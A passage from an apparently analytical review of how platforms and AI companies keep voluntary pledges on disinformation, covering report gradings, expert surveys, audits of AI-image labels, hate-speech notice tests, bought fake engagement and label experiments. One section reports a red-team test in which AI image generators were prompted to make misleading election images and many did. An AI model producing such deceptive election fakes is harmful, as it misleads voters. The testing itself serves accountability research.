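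The €25 million is also doubtful as evidence of an additional effect, because it is probably the money Google had pledged to the European Media and Information Fund over five years. Google cited that fund in its EU report of early 2023, a year before the Munich meeting.

A company can also lose marks for candour. Adobe told Warner that it didn't think tools for detecting AI-made content were accurate enough yet and that it preferred to focus on recording where files come from. The Brennan Center gave this as one reason for rating Adobe as having only partly met the commitment on detection. A company that had deployed an unreliable detector and described it confidently might have scored higher.

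Adobe also received "not met" for assessing the risks of its AI models, because it did not mention the subject in its reports. Amazon's rating on the same commitment rose from "partly met" for its letter to Warner to "met" in December, when it described adversarial testing of its new Nova models. The rise could reflect either more testing or a better explanation of what Amazon was doing. Gradings of the companies' White House commitments have the same problem because they also rely on published information.

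The accord's cautious wording also affected the ratings. Some commitments state that companies will act "by" doing particular things, while others list what their work "might include". The Brennan Center judged companies more strictly on the first kind than on the second. This is a fair reading of what the companies had promised, but it makes it easier for them to be rated as keeping a vague promise.

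### What fact-checkers and researchers answered

Fact-checkers and researchers know things a platform's report may leave out, such as whether the platform answered their emails or gave them data they could use. Between December 2024 and February 2025, Botan and Meyer surveyed 91 experts from 25 countries who belonged to EDMO's network or worked with it. A third were academics, and most of the others came from newsrooms, fact-checking organisations, charities and media-literacy groups.

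The experts answered only the parts of the survey that matched their expertise, which gave 21 usable responses on help for users, 35 on help for researchers and 41 on help for fact-checkers. They listed the platforms' tools, activities and agreements they knew of and rated most of them from very poor to excellent. Their ratings sometimes differed sharply from the grades that Botan and Meyer's reviewers gave the same companies' reports.

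| Company | Grade for reporting on data access | Researchers' rating of data access | Grade for reporting on cooperation with fact-checkers | Fact-checkers' overall experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Partial | Excellent | Partial | Good to fair |
| Google | Partial | Good | High | Good to fair |
| TikTok | High | Poor | Partial | Poor |
| Microsoft | Low | Very poor | Low | Fair to poor |

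TikTok received the best grade for its reporting on data access, because it published documentation for its research interface and figures on applications from each country. But researchers rated the access itself poor. One complained that the interface's data didn't match what researchers could collect directly from the site, which ruled out many research questions. Meta reported less about its data tools, but researchers found them useful or very useful. If these answers are typical, a scorecard based on reports would rank the two companies in the wrong order.

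The answers may not be typical, because there were so few. TikTok's rating for data access rests on two mentions of its tools, compared with 17 for Meta's. Nobody listed a Microsoft tool, and the survey recorded this as "very poor". Botan and Meyer likewise described the platforms' media-literacy tools as very poor overall, largely because many respondents couldn't name any. Respondents usually rated the tools they did name as fair or good. The survey therefore measures how many people in the network had come across a tool as well as how good it was.

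*Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, looks more closely at the fact-checkers. Its 41 respondents came from 21 EU countries and had 50 agreements with platforms. These numbers match the fact-checking part of the EDMO survey, so the two publications almost certainly analyse the same answers and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

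Botan asked the fact-checkers to rate their agreements, how platforms used their work, and the data they received about its effects. Respondents could also describe their experience in their own words. Of the 50 agreements, 18 were with Facebook and 18 with Instagram, and many probably involved the same organisations, since Meta owns both services. Google Search, TikTok and Bing had four each, YouTube had two and LinkedIn had none. Respondents generally rated their experience as good or fair with Meta and Google, mostly poor with Bing, and poor or very poor with TikTok.

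The fact-checkers' main complaint about all the platforms was the lack of feedback. They rarely found out whether their work had led a platform to label a post or show it to fewer people. They also said that communication was slow and irregular, and that the available data was too limited for them to measure their own influence.

Botan's conclusion that the platforms' cooperation is "more performative than substantive" is stronger than the answers support. Meta accounts for 36 of the 50 agreements, and the people who worked with it were fairly satisfied. A platform may also have used a fact-checker's work without telling them. According to EFCSN, Facebook reported using 150,000 fact-checking articles to label more than 27 million items in the EU in the second half of 2024. That is Meta's own number, but anyone using Facebook can see the labels. The complaint about feedback still bears directly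 on compliance, because the code commits platforms to give fact-checkers information about the effects of their work.

EDMO invited the respondents rather than sampling them at random, and most held senior positions such as editor-in-chief or head of a fact-checking unit. Such people know the contracts well, but they have reason to be polite about a platform that funds their organisation and harsh about one that turned it down. The timing may also have affected the results, since Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, while the survey was under way.

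EFCSN ran a separate survey of 40 fact-checking organisations between July and September 2025, asking how much disinformation they saw on each platform and what the platform did after they published a correction. Of the respondents, 97.5 percent regarded Facebook, TikTok and YouTube as main platforms for hosting or promoting disinformation, and 87.5 percent thought the same of X. They knew much less about Microsoft's services because only a fifth monitored LinkedIn and fewer than a tenth monitored Bing.

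The answers about what happens after a correction are more useful for judging the code. Respondents credited Facebook, Instagram and, to a lesser extent, TikTok with taking visible steps. They thought X, YouTube and Telegram did too little or almost nothing. X's poor rating fits the idea that membership matters, since it had left the code two years earlier, but YouTube's does not. YouTube was still a signatory, and until early 2025 it had also been signed up to the fact-checking commitments. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all had a working fact-checking programme, which YouTube never set up in Europe despite having promised to use fact-checkers' work.

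## Outside tests of whether the promised actions happen

A tester can check a promise by setting up the situation it covers and recording what the company does. If a platform has promised to label AI-made pictures, the tester makes some, posts them and counts how many are labelled. Shops test their staff in much the same way, by sending in people who pose as customers. Testers can learn more this way than fact-checkers who file a correction and know only what they happen to notice afterwards.

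An outside tester knows how many times a company should have acted, a number that companies rarely disclose in their own reports. For example, someone who posts 105 AI-made images knows that all 105 should be labeled. But the result covers only the cases the tester chose, and that choice can greatly affect the score.

### Posting AI-made images and counting the labels

In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested whether Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube label AI-made content. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI-made images or videos, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Pinterest did best, at 55 percent. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its in-app tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute the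 findings and said labelling would improve over time.

Labelling had improved on most platforms by March 2026, when Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that hadn't improved. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two audits used different mixes of files. The cause is also uncertain, because Google had begun to mark its files more consistently, new laws were due in August, and the first audit had embarrassed the companies.

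A label appears only if four steps all work. The AI tool has to write a marker into the file, the marker has to survive saving and uploading, and the platform has to find it and then show a label. If each step worked 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, only 41 percent of files (0.8⁴) would get a label, even though every company involved could truthfully say that its own part usually works.

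Much of the trouble in March came at the third step, according to an analysis by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. OpenAI and Google both write C2PA records, but they use different versions of the standard. Meta's tool writes a simpler tag that IPTC maintains, and apparently no C2PA record, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. LinkedIn recognised all the files from OpenAI and Google but none from Meta. Pinterest recognised files from OpenAI and Meta but not from Google. Both platforms could therefore read markers from two of the three toolmakers, which alone would produce a score of 67 percent if the files were evenly divided among the three. Instagram seems to look for the simpler tag and ignore C2PA.

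The percentages therefore depend heavily on which tools the tester used. If the tester had posted only OpenAI's files, LinkedIn would have scored 100 percent, and with only Meta's it would have scored zero. Posting thousands more files of the same kinds wouldn't have made the score more representative.

The other steps fail too. Indicator found that the device used to upload a file affected whether it got a label, which suggests that some markers are lost during upload. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that platforms sometimes read C2PA data for internal purposes without showing users anything. Labels that platforms do apply may be easy to miss. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) points out that Meta puts its label in a menu that users have to open, and YouTube puts its label in the video description.

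An audit can show that a label is missing, but not whether the cause is incompatible software or lack of interest. Brendan Quinn, who runs IPTC, told Indicator that platforms could implement C2PA "tomorrow" if they made it a priority. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, said there might be real technical obstacles but wanted companies to name them.

Indicator's files were also easy cases because they came from well-known tools whose makers had promised to mark their output, and nobody had tried to remove the markers. Someone who wants to deceive people can use another tool. Science Feedback examined false posts that had circulated on six platforms in October 2025, the month of Indicator's first audit. Only 16.5 percent of those containing AI-made images or video carried a visible label. This figure isn't strictly comparable with Indicator's, because Science Feedback included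 Facebook and X, and X doesn't require labels. The fact-checkers also had to recognise AI content by eye and may have missed the most convincing fakes. Still, labelling probably works less well on false posts, where it matters most, than on a tester's files.

On 2 August 2026, laws took effect in California and the EU that require makers of AI tools to offer the public a way to detect their output. That month, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS tested whether 13 large providers complied. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the test images from its own tool.

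"All" is a strict standard because a detector failed it by missing a single image. The legal position also varied. California's law applied at once to providers with at least a million users. In the EU, the 82 companies that had signed the relevant part of a new code of practice had agreed to build a detector, while other providers had until 2 December to make their content detectable in some way. But anyone with a browser could check whether a company offered a public detector, and the providers had known the date in advance. About half of them had not yet met that requirement.

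### Timing the answer to a hate-speech notice

The longest series of outside tests comes from another EU code, which covers illegal hate speech. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed it in May 2016. They promised to review most notices within 24 hours and remove any illegal hate speech they found. The Commission added regular monitoring to give them a reason to comply, according to *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (2025).

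In each round, civil society groups ask platforms to remove posts and record how long the review takes, what the platform decides and what feedback it gives, as EUbusiness explains. The 2021 round involved 35 organisations, which sent 4,543 notices over six weeks, the legal journal eucrim reported. The European Commission lists seven rounds under the original code, and its factsheets give these averages:

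| Round | Notices reviewed within 24 hours | Posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| May 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| December 2017 | 82% | 70% |
| December 2018 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% |

The first column measures whether companies kept a precise promise. The second, the removal rate, is harder to interpret because a platform may leave a post up after concluding that it is legal. A rate of 64 percent could mean that platforms left up about a third of the illegal posts, or that the monitors were wrong in about a third of their reports.

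Individual companies often moved against the average. The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2021) reports that Instagram's removal rate rose from 42 to 66 percent and Twitter's from 36 to 50 percent in 2021, while the overall rate fell. *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) reports that TikTok reviewed 92 percent of notices within a day, up from 83 percent a year earlier, and was the only company to get faster.

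The early rise may show that a voluntary code with regular tests can work, as some claim, but the tests do not separate the code's effect from that of a German law. The law, passed in June 2017, threatened platforms with heavy fines if they systematically failed to remove plainly illegal posts within 24 hours. The largest jump in speed, from 51 to 82 percent, came in the second half of that year.

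The later fall fits poorly with the sociological account of pledges, which predicts that shared professional norms will keep practice steady or improve it. The theory that companies make pledges to head off laws fits somewhat better, because EU negotiators had agreed on the DSA by the spring of 2022 and voluntary effort could no longer prevent it. But the timing alone doesn't show that the agreement caused the fall, and the theory doesn't explain why TikTok sped up.

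A revised code came under the DSA in January 2025. Its signatories promised best efforts to review at least two thirds of the monitors' notices within 24 hours, EUbusiness reported. The first tests ran from early November to mid-December 2025, with a lower pass mark of 50 percent. According to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026), the platforms kept their commitment to review most notices in time. Szczepanski (2026), in *Online Hate Moderation*, gives averages of 57.7 percent reviewed and 60.6 percent removed. That review rate is above the pass mark but below the two-thirds target.

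Szczepanski describes the removal rate as slightly lower than in 2022, but the Commission warns against such comparisons because the method changed considerably. Only five services, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, received any relevant notices. All except X regarded a significant share of the cases as disputed or mistaken. Many of the mistakes seem to have happened because monitors used the wrong reporting channel, and a slow response to a notice sent that way is weak evidence of how a platform treats its users.

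The Commission calls the exercise "mystery shopping", but every signatory had agreed to take part. A company that expects a test of at most six weeks could put its best reviewers on duty and move them elsewhere afterwards. The official results don't compare announced test periods with unannounced ones, so they can't show whether this happens. An experiment with fake followers suggests how much a company's attention can matter.

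### Buying fake engagement

Signatories to the disinformation code report on manipulation tactics, including fake followers, likes and comments. Since 2019 the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, has bought fake engagement to see whether platforms remove it. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round, from autumn 2025. The researchers published 126 posts from 28 fake accounts and paid commercial sellers €252 to promote them. More than 30,000 other fake accounts supplied about 100,000 comments, likes, shares and views, and the researchers then tracked how many disappeared.

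| Platform | In the disinformation code in 2025 | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Bought activity still online after four weeks, 2024 | Same, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | No | 82% | 62% | 43% |
| YouTube | Yes | 55% | 79% | 56% |
| Facebook | Yes | 39% | 93% | 79% |
| Instagram | Yes | 22% | 99% | 84% |
| TikTok | Yes | 4% | 100% | 68% or 83% |

The publication gives two figures for TikTok, one in a table and the other in the text. With either figure, all five platforms did better than in 2024.

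The seven platforms tested removed an average of 50 percent of fake accounts, up from 13 percent in 2024. But that average includes X, which left the code in 2023, and the Russian network VKontakte, which removed 96 percent. The four signatory services in the table averaged only 30 percent. Removing fake accounts also doesn't always remove their activity. Bluesky deleted 55 percent of the accounts but left all their likes, comments and other activity.

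Platforms' openness was a poor guide to their enforcement in this test. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues rated TikTok the most transparent platform, and it was the only one that agreed to discuss the results, but it removed only 4 percent of the fake accounts. X removed 82 percent, although it published no new enforcement figures during the period. The results also suggest that TikTok may once have reported a very low share of fake accounts under the code because it failed to find many of them.

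When the researchers showed TikTok a sample of the manipulated posts, the fake activity on them disappeared, but similar activity remained on the posts TikTok hadn't been shown. The company could evidently remove fake activity once someone pointed it out, but its routine checks had missed it. If platforms respond the same way to notices from known hate-speech monitors, the official monitoring rounds will overstate how well platforms handle notices from ordinary users.

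Ordinary reporting achieved much less. The researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts through the platforms' normal channels, and no platform removed more than a quarter of them within five days. That was still better than in 2019, when NATO StratCom COE found that more than 95 percent of the accounts it had reported were still active three weeks later.

Sellers' prices are a rough check on these results, since better enforcement should make fake engagement harder to supply and so more expensive. X became the most expensive platform for a standard package of likes, comments, views and followers, which fits its high removal rate. But the price on Facebook fell even though the platform removed more than before. Prices also depend on demand and competition between sellers.

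These tests show little about how signing the code affects a platform's behavior. X removed more of the bought activity in each round after it left the code, perhaps because automated accounts annoy its users and advertisers whether or not it has signed. The researchers also bought engagement only for non-political posts, and platforms may watch political posts more closely.

### Measuring how much false content people see

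The tests so far measure what platforms do, while the disinformation code's promised "structural indicators" were meant to measure the results, starting with how common disinformation is on each service. In 2023 Meta, YouTube, TikTok and LinkedIn paid TrustLab, a monitoring company, to produce the first figures, which appeared in the Code of Practice on Disinformation's *A Comparative Analysis of the Prevalence and Sources of Disinformation* (2023).

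In Poland, Slovakia and Spain, TrustLab searched each platform for keywords associated with disinformation and collected 6,155 posts. On Twitter, 43 percent of the results were false or misleading, compared with 31 percent on Facebook and 8 percent on YouTube. TrustLab called this share discoverability. It reflects what people find when they search for a dubious subject, which most people don't spend their time online doing. The same platforms commissioned a second measurement, the Code of Practice on Disinformation's *A Comparative Analysis of the Prevalence of Misinformation and Sources of Disinformation* (2024), which added France.

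Science Feedback tried to measure what people actually see. For its second round, it collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 on health, climate, migration, national politics and the war in Ukraine, in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. It then drew 500 posts per platform and country, giving each post a chance of selection proportional to its views. A video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be picked as one with 10,000. Professional fact-checkers classified the posts, and Science Feedback calculated:

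prevalence = false or misleading posts ÷ (false or misleading + credible + unverifiable posts)

The result was 25 percent for TikTok, 15 percent for Facebook, 12 percent for YouTube, 11 percent for X, 8 percent for Instagram and 1 percent for LinkedIn. The denominator excludes dance videos, sport and everything else unrelated to public affairs, and about half of the search terms were ones that often or mainly turn up in misleading posts, so the TikTok figure doesn't mean that a quarter of everything on the platform is false.

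X had the highest score in TrustLab's study but came fourth of six in this one. Different methods may explain much of that, since a platform can return many false posts to people who search for them and show fewer to everyone else. The studies were also two years apart.

The choice of search terms makes the figures less certain than they look. In the first round, in spring 2025, the estimate for TikTok was about 20 percent, with a sampling error range of 17.9 to 22.6 percent. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) widened that range to 14.8–26.9 percent by also allowing for fact-checkers' errors and for the possibility that other keywords would have retrieved other posts. TikTok's later figure of 25 percent falls within the wider range. The increase may still be real, because some of the error cancels out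 between the two rounds if the keywords stayed much the same.

The prevalence of false posts has no obvious relationship to membership of the code. X, which had left, had a lower share of false posts than Facebook or TikTok, which had stayed. LinkedIn had by far the lowest share, although its owner received the worst grades for reporting. That is probably more because people use LinkedIn largely to talk about work than because of any promise to the EU. Prevalence also didn't clearly fall on any of the larger platforms after the code gained legal backing in July 2025, though three months was a short time to see an effect.

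Science Feedback also looked at a more specific promise, to stop disinformation from earning money. It identified accounts that had repeatedly posted false claims and were large and active enough to qualify for a share of advertising revenue. On YouTube, 81 percent of these accounts appeared to receive a share, compared with 90 percent of credible channels. On Facebook, the figures were 22 and 51 percent. Facebook seems to distinguish between the two groups much more than YouTube does. But two false posts were enough for an account to be included, and a platform may have promised to cut off only accounts that systematically break its rules. Most platforms had also withdrawn from some of the code's measures on advertising money in early 2025.

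The project also became an unplanned test of data access. Science Feedback asked all six platforms for a random sample of public posts, citing researchers' rights under the DSA. LinkedIn supplied one. TikTok and YouTube gave access to their research interfaces, which can't produce a random sample. X refused and didn't answer an appeal. Meta's two platforms never replied. Researchers in the EDMO survey had a good opinion of Meta's data tools, but they were rating tools they already had access to, so the survey would have missed people whose requests went unanswered.

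### Asking image generators for election fakes

The best-known test related to the Munich accord appeared less than three weeks after the signing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, put 40 requests for misleading election images to each of four AI tools. Half concerned Joe Biden or Donald Trump in compromising situations, and the rest supposed fraud or intimidation at the polls. The researchers tried each request in more than one form, and a tool failed if any form produced an image that at least two of three researchers found realistic and potentially misleading. Of the tools' makers, OpenAI, Microsoft and Stability AI had signed the accord, and Midjourney had not.

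| Tool | Maker | Failures, all requests | Candidates | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | Midjourney | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Image Creator | Microsoft | 38% | 0% | 75% |
| DreamStudio | Stability AI | 35% | 30% | 40% |
| ChatGPT Plus | OpenAI | 28% | 0% | 55% |

The signatories' tools failed about half as often as Midjourney's. Almost all of this gap must be due to selection rather than the accord; the more careful companies were the ones that signed. Companies need longer than three weeks to rebuild their safeguards, and the signatories' policies on election images were mostly older than the accord. The test is more useful as a baseline. To find out what the accord changed, someone would have to repeat the same requests on the same tools months later and check whether the signatories had improved more than Midjourney.

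The results for candidates and voting differ because Microsoft and OpenAI had blocked pictures of the two politicians but not invented scenes of ballots in a rubbish bin. A picture of discarded ballots also arguably falls outside the kinds of fake the accord covers, and the signatories didn't plainly promise that their tools would refuse to make deceptive images. Microsoft's poor result on voting images, a 75 percent failure rate, therefore doesn't clearly break the accord.

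DreamStudio rarely refused a request, and many of its images passed as harmless only because they contained obvious errors. A better image generator with the same safeguards would have failed more often. Scores on such tests can therefore get worse as the technology improves, even if a company's precautions stay the same.

The weakness in images seems to have persisted. A 2026 Brennan Center study found that leading chatbots rejected false claims about elections while image generators from the same companies produced fake evidence for them, according to a summary in AInauten's *Chatbots argue against election conspiracy theories, then willingly illustrate them*. Such tests show what a tool can be made to do, but they don't measure how often people ask for such images or whether anyone believes them.

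The 2026 American midterms provided plenty of real cases. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that candidates in the Texas primaries used AI to mock opponents and dramatise their attacks. In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee published an ad in which an AI-made likeness of James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, read out posts from X. Talarico had written the posts, but the footage was fake, according to PolitiFact.

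The campaigns and groups behind such ads never signed the Munich accord, so they don't violate it by failing to tell viewers that they used AI. In 2025, Texas legislators considered a bill that would have required political advertisers to disclose AI use, according to The Texas Tribune, but the rule was not in place for the 2026 primaries.

One case suggests the hidden markers the signatories promised to work on can be useful. In June 2026 Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, posted an image of what looked like a female version of Talarico. When PolitiFact looked into it, a check with Google's Gemini indicated that Google's AI had made or edited most or all of the image. Google's tool had presumably left such a marker. But a hidden marker helps only people who already suspect an image and know which company's detector to try.

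## Experiments on readers who see trust labels

Visible labels can reach people who would never think to run an image through a detector. A source rating such as NewsGuard's may also reward good publishers. If bad ratings send readers from careless publishers to careful ones, both have a reason to do better. Whether readers respond to ratings this way is easier to test than how companies respond, because researchers can randomly choose which readers see a label.

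### NewsGuard in people's own browsers

The most realistic test of a source rating took place in the summer of 2020. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) studied NewsGuard's browser extension, which puts a small shield beside links in search results and social media feeds. The shield is green for sites that score at least 60 out of 100 and red for sites that score lower. The polling company YouGov surveyed 3,337 American adults at both the start and the end of the study, and 968 participants also let it record which sites they visited on their computers.

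Researchers can't make people install software, so they offered a random group an incentive to install NewsGuard, after asking everyone whether they would be willing to install an extension. The main analysis compares everyone who was offered the incentive with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they installed anything. Suppose 80 of 100 people offered the incentive install the extension, and each then reads news that scores 5 points higher. The group's average rises by only 4 points, because it includes the 20 who didn't install it. Comparing installers with non-installers would avoid this dilution but reintroduce selection bias, since people who accept such a tool may already read different news.

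It isn't entirely clear how many people installed the extension. Aslett and colleagues report that 95 percent of the encouraged group passed a first check that it was running and that 80 percent also passed a second check weeks later. Elsewhere they report that 57 percent of the encouraged people who finished the study installed it.

After about three weeks, the encouragement had no measurable effect on how often the average person visited reliable or unreliable news sites, or on the average NewsGuard score of the sites they visited. The surveys also showed no effect on trust in the media, political cynicism, hostility towards the other party, or belief in true and false statements about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. Aslett told Nieman Lab that the team had expected a positive effect (*Do browser extensions keep anyone away from fake news sites?*, 2022).

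The study was fairly sensitive, so its null result is informative. It had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 6.5 percent of a standard deviation on attitudes, or 8.9 percent on browsing. The standard deviation measures how widely people differ. Men's heights have a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres, so 8.9 percent of that would be 6 millimetres. For the people who installed the extension, the detectable effect on browsing was about 11 percent of a standard deviation if 80 percent of the group installed it, and 16 percent if 57 percent did. All of these figures are below the 20 percent that researchers conventionally call a small effect.

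But the average can stay nearly the same even if a few people change a lot, and most participants in this study had little room to improve. More than 65 percent of those with browsing data had visited no unreliable news site in the weeks before the study began, and the average score of the news people read was already 87.6. If only a tenth of participants could improve, they would have to improve by 89 percent of a standard deviation to raise the overall average by 8.9 percent of one.

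Aslett and colleagues therefore looked separately at the tenth of participants with the worst news diets. In this group, the encouragement raised the average reliability score by 5.4 percent while the extension was working. On 1 July NewsGuard began charging for it and the free shields lost their colours, yet the estimated gain over the next two weeks was 8.6 percent. People may have learned by then which sites to avoid.

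This is the most encouraging result in the study and also the least certain. The researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance, and it covers only about 97 people (a tenth of 968), divided between the two groups. They found no effect among older people, Republicans or people with weak digital skills, three groups that are more likely to see unreliable news. An average score can also rise when someone adds good sites without giving up the bad ones.

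The researchers couldn't see how often shields appeared on participants' screens. The median participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages, where shields for several sites would appear together. Part of the null result may therefore be due to people rarely seeing the shields.

### Why surveys find more

Survey experiments on source ratings tend to give better results. In *Displaying News Source Trustworthiness Ratings Reduces Sharing Intentions for False News Posts*, Celadin, Capraro and colleagues (2023) showed 1,627 Americans 24 headlines, half of them false, and asked how likely they would be to share each one. Some participants saw ratings of one to five stars for the sources of half the headlines. When the ratings came from professional fact-checkers, willingness to share the rated false headlines fell by 0.084 on a scale from 0 to 1, while willingness to share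 true ones didn't change. Ratings by ordinary people had about half that effect.

Participants also became less willing to share false headlines that had no rating, perhaps because the stars on other headlines made them think about accuracy. This is the opposite of the implied truth effect, in which people trust unlabelled content more because they assume someone has checked it.

These results don't contradict the NewsGuard study, which measured something different. Celadin and colleagues point out that people often share posts without much thought, so a reminder may change sharing more easily than reading. Their participants also only stated an intention, which had no consequences for them. They had read an explanation of the stars beforehand, and the results exclude anyone who failed an attention check.

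The mix of content matters at least as much. Suppose a label makes people a fifth less likely to pick an unreliable source. In a survey where half the items come from such sources, their share falls from 50 to 40 percent. If they make up 2 percent of someone's normal reading, their share falls to 1.6 percent, a change that would be hard to detect in a study of browsing. The ratings in the survey also matched the truth of the headlines unusually well, since every false headline came from a site known for fabrication or distortion and every true one came from a highly rated source.

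Participants may also behave better when they know someone is studying them. As *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) explains, researchers can reduce this problem by working on live platforms, where users often don't know about the experiment. The NewsGuard participants knew they were in a study, but for most of those weeks they were using the internet as usual.

Readers may also have other ways to judge a source. In *Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News* (2023), Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues asked people to assess popular articles within 48 hours of publication. They judged the articles more accurately when they knew the source, and the benefit was greatest when they visited the source's website, where the design and advertisements offer further clues. A shield therefore adds less for readers who would have noticed those clues without it.

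### Labels on state-run media

In 2020 Twitter and Facebook began to label outlets controlled by governments such as Russia's and China's. These labels identify who controls an outlet but do not rate its accuracy, so readers have to work out what that control implies.

Many readers don't notice trust labels. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* describes an experiment from May 2022 in which 2,555 Americans read tweets with labels copied from Twitter's design, a line of small grey text under the account name. On a four-point scale, people rated the accuracy of false tweets at 1.92 without the state-media label and 1.96 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. A fact-check label lowered the rating to 1.73. Only 15 to 31 percent of participants remembered the state-media label, compared with 52 percent for the fact-check label, even though 84 percent could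 pick out a tweet they had read.

The fact-check label was larger and blue, but it also warned that the claim was false, so the comparison can't show the effect of visibility alone. An earlier experiment by Arnold and colleagues, which used a red alert symbol, did find that a state-media label reduced belief. Some readers may also take a state-media label as a recommendation. A third of the participants in the 2022 experiment said they trusted state-affiliated media at least moderately.

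*Countering State-Controlled Media Propaganda Through Labeling*, by Moravec and colleagues, combines two experiments with data on real Facebook engagement before and after the labels appeared. It reports that labels reduced engagement only when users noticed them and disliked the country concerned. A label for a well-liked country such as Canada might even increase engagement. One of the researchers told Engadget that many users had probably missed the labels because Facebook introduced them so quietly. The engagement data are harder to interpret than the experiments because Facebook also began blocking the labeled outlets' advertisements to people in the United States in the month the labels appeared (Gleicher, 2020, *Labeling State-Controlled Media On Facebook*).

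After Twitter removed its labels in April 2023, likes and reposts for 12 Russian, Chinese and Iranian state outlets rose 70 percent, from 2.93 million in the 90 days before the change to about 4.98 million in the 90 days after it, according to a NewsGuard count reported in The Hill's *Russia, China, Iran state media see boost on X*. But Twitter had also stopped limiting how widely these accounts' posts spread. According to DFRLab's *State-controlled media experience sudden Twitter gains after unannounced platform policy change* (2023), the accounts had begun to gain followers around 29 March, before the labels disappeared. Much of the increase probably came from the platform's recommendations, and the figures can't show whether removing the labels contributed.

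### Labels on AI-made content

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans misleading AI-made images, some with one of several labels. Every label reduced belief in the claim the image seemed to support. In the first of two experiments, a plain "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations. In the second, a label that also warned that the image could mislead people lowered it by 0.34 standard deviations. The plain label had no clear effect on whether people said they would share the post.

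All of those images were misleading, so any extra doubt counted as an improvement. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on 1,354 people in the United States and the EU, using 24 posts that combined true and false claims with AI-made images and ordinary photographs. With labels, people correctly rejected 84.9 percent of the false claims that came with AI images, compared with 82.1 percent without labels. But the labels also made people less willing to believe true claims with AI images, and more willing to believe false claims with ordinary photographs. Overall, the labels made people slightly worse at telling true from false, though that result only just reached statistical significance.

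Participants seem to have treated the label as a judgment on whether the claim was true, and the absence of a label as a sign that it was. Users who have learned to rely on labels may therefore trust AI-made posts more when platforms fail to label them. In the outside tests, most platforms failed to label at least a third of AI-made posts. Even so, about three quarters of the people who saw labels in this experiment wanted them on real platforms.

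The loss of trust in true content also occurs with text. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi found that readers doubted headlines labelled as AI-made even when they were true or a person had written them. They attribute this to readers assuming "full AI automation". They didn't find that unlabelled headlines gained trust, so that side effect may be specific to images or depend on how an experiment presents the labels.

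In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income and told half of them that ChatGPT had produced it. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and made readers less interested in the policy, but it didn't change support for the policy or general concern about misinformation. This drop in perceived accuracy was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of how AI is used to produce news. It may therefore have shrunk since the survey in mid-2024, as people have become used to AI.

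A publisher will care more about whether readers come back. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) showed 2,870 British adults a real article from The Conversation, a news site written by academics, and then offered them its newsletter. The article came with either its original photograph or a closely matched AI image, with or without a line stating where the picture came from.

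| Picture | Thought it was AI-made | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Photograph, agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image, labelled | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Demand for the newsletter barely changed, and the study could rule out average effects larger than about 5.5 to 7.8 percentage points. But people who believed the picture was AI-made were about 10 points less likely to want the newsletter, even when the picture was a real photograph. Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs drive behaviour, which is plausible, but they randomised the pictures and labels, not the beliefs. People who already distrust the news may be more likely to suspect that a picture is fake.

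The label raised the share of people who thought the AI image was AI-made by only 5.8 percentage points, and almost half the people who saw the label still said the picture wasn't AI-made. Even if believing an image is AI-made lowers a publisher's score by 10 points, the label would lower the average score by only about 0.6 points, far too little for this experiment to detect.

### Content Credentials and trust in the source

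AI labels usually reduce trust in a publisher, whereas Content Credentials can raise it by showing where a picture came from. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026) tested this with 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway. Participants saw previews of news articles with no credential, a logo, basic details about the picture, or a full record that included how the outlet had verified it. Compared with no credential, the logo raised trust in the outlet by 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, basic details by 0.29 and the full record by 0.50.

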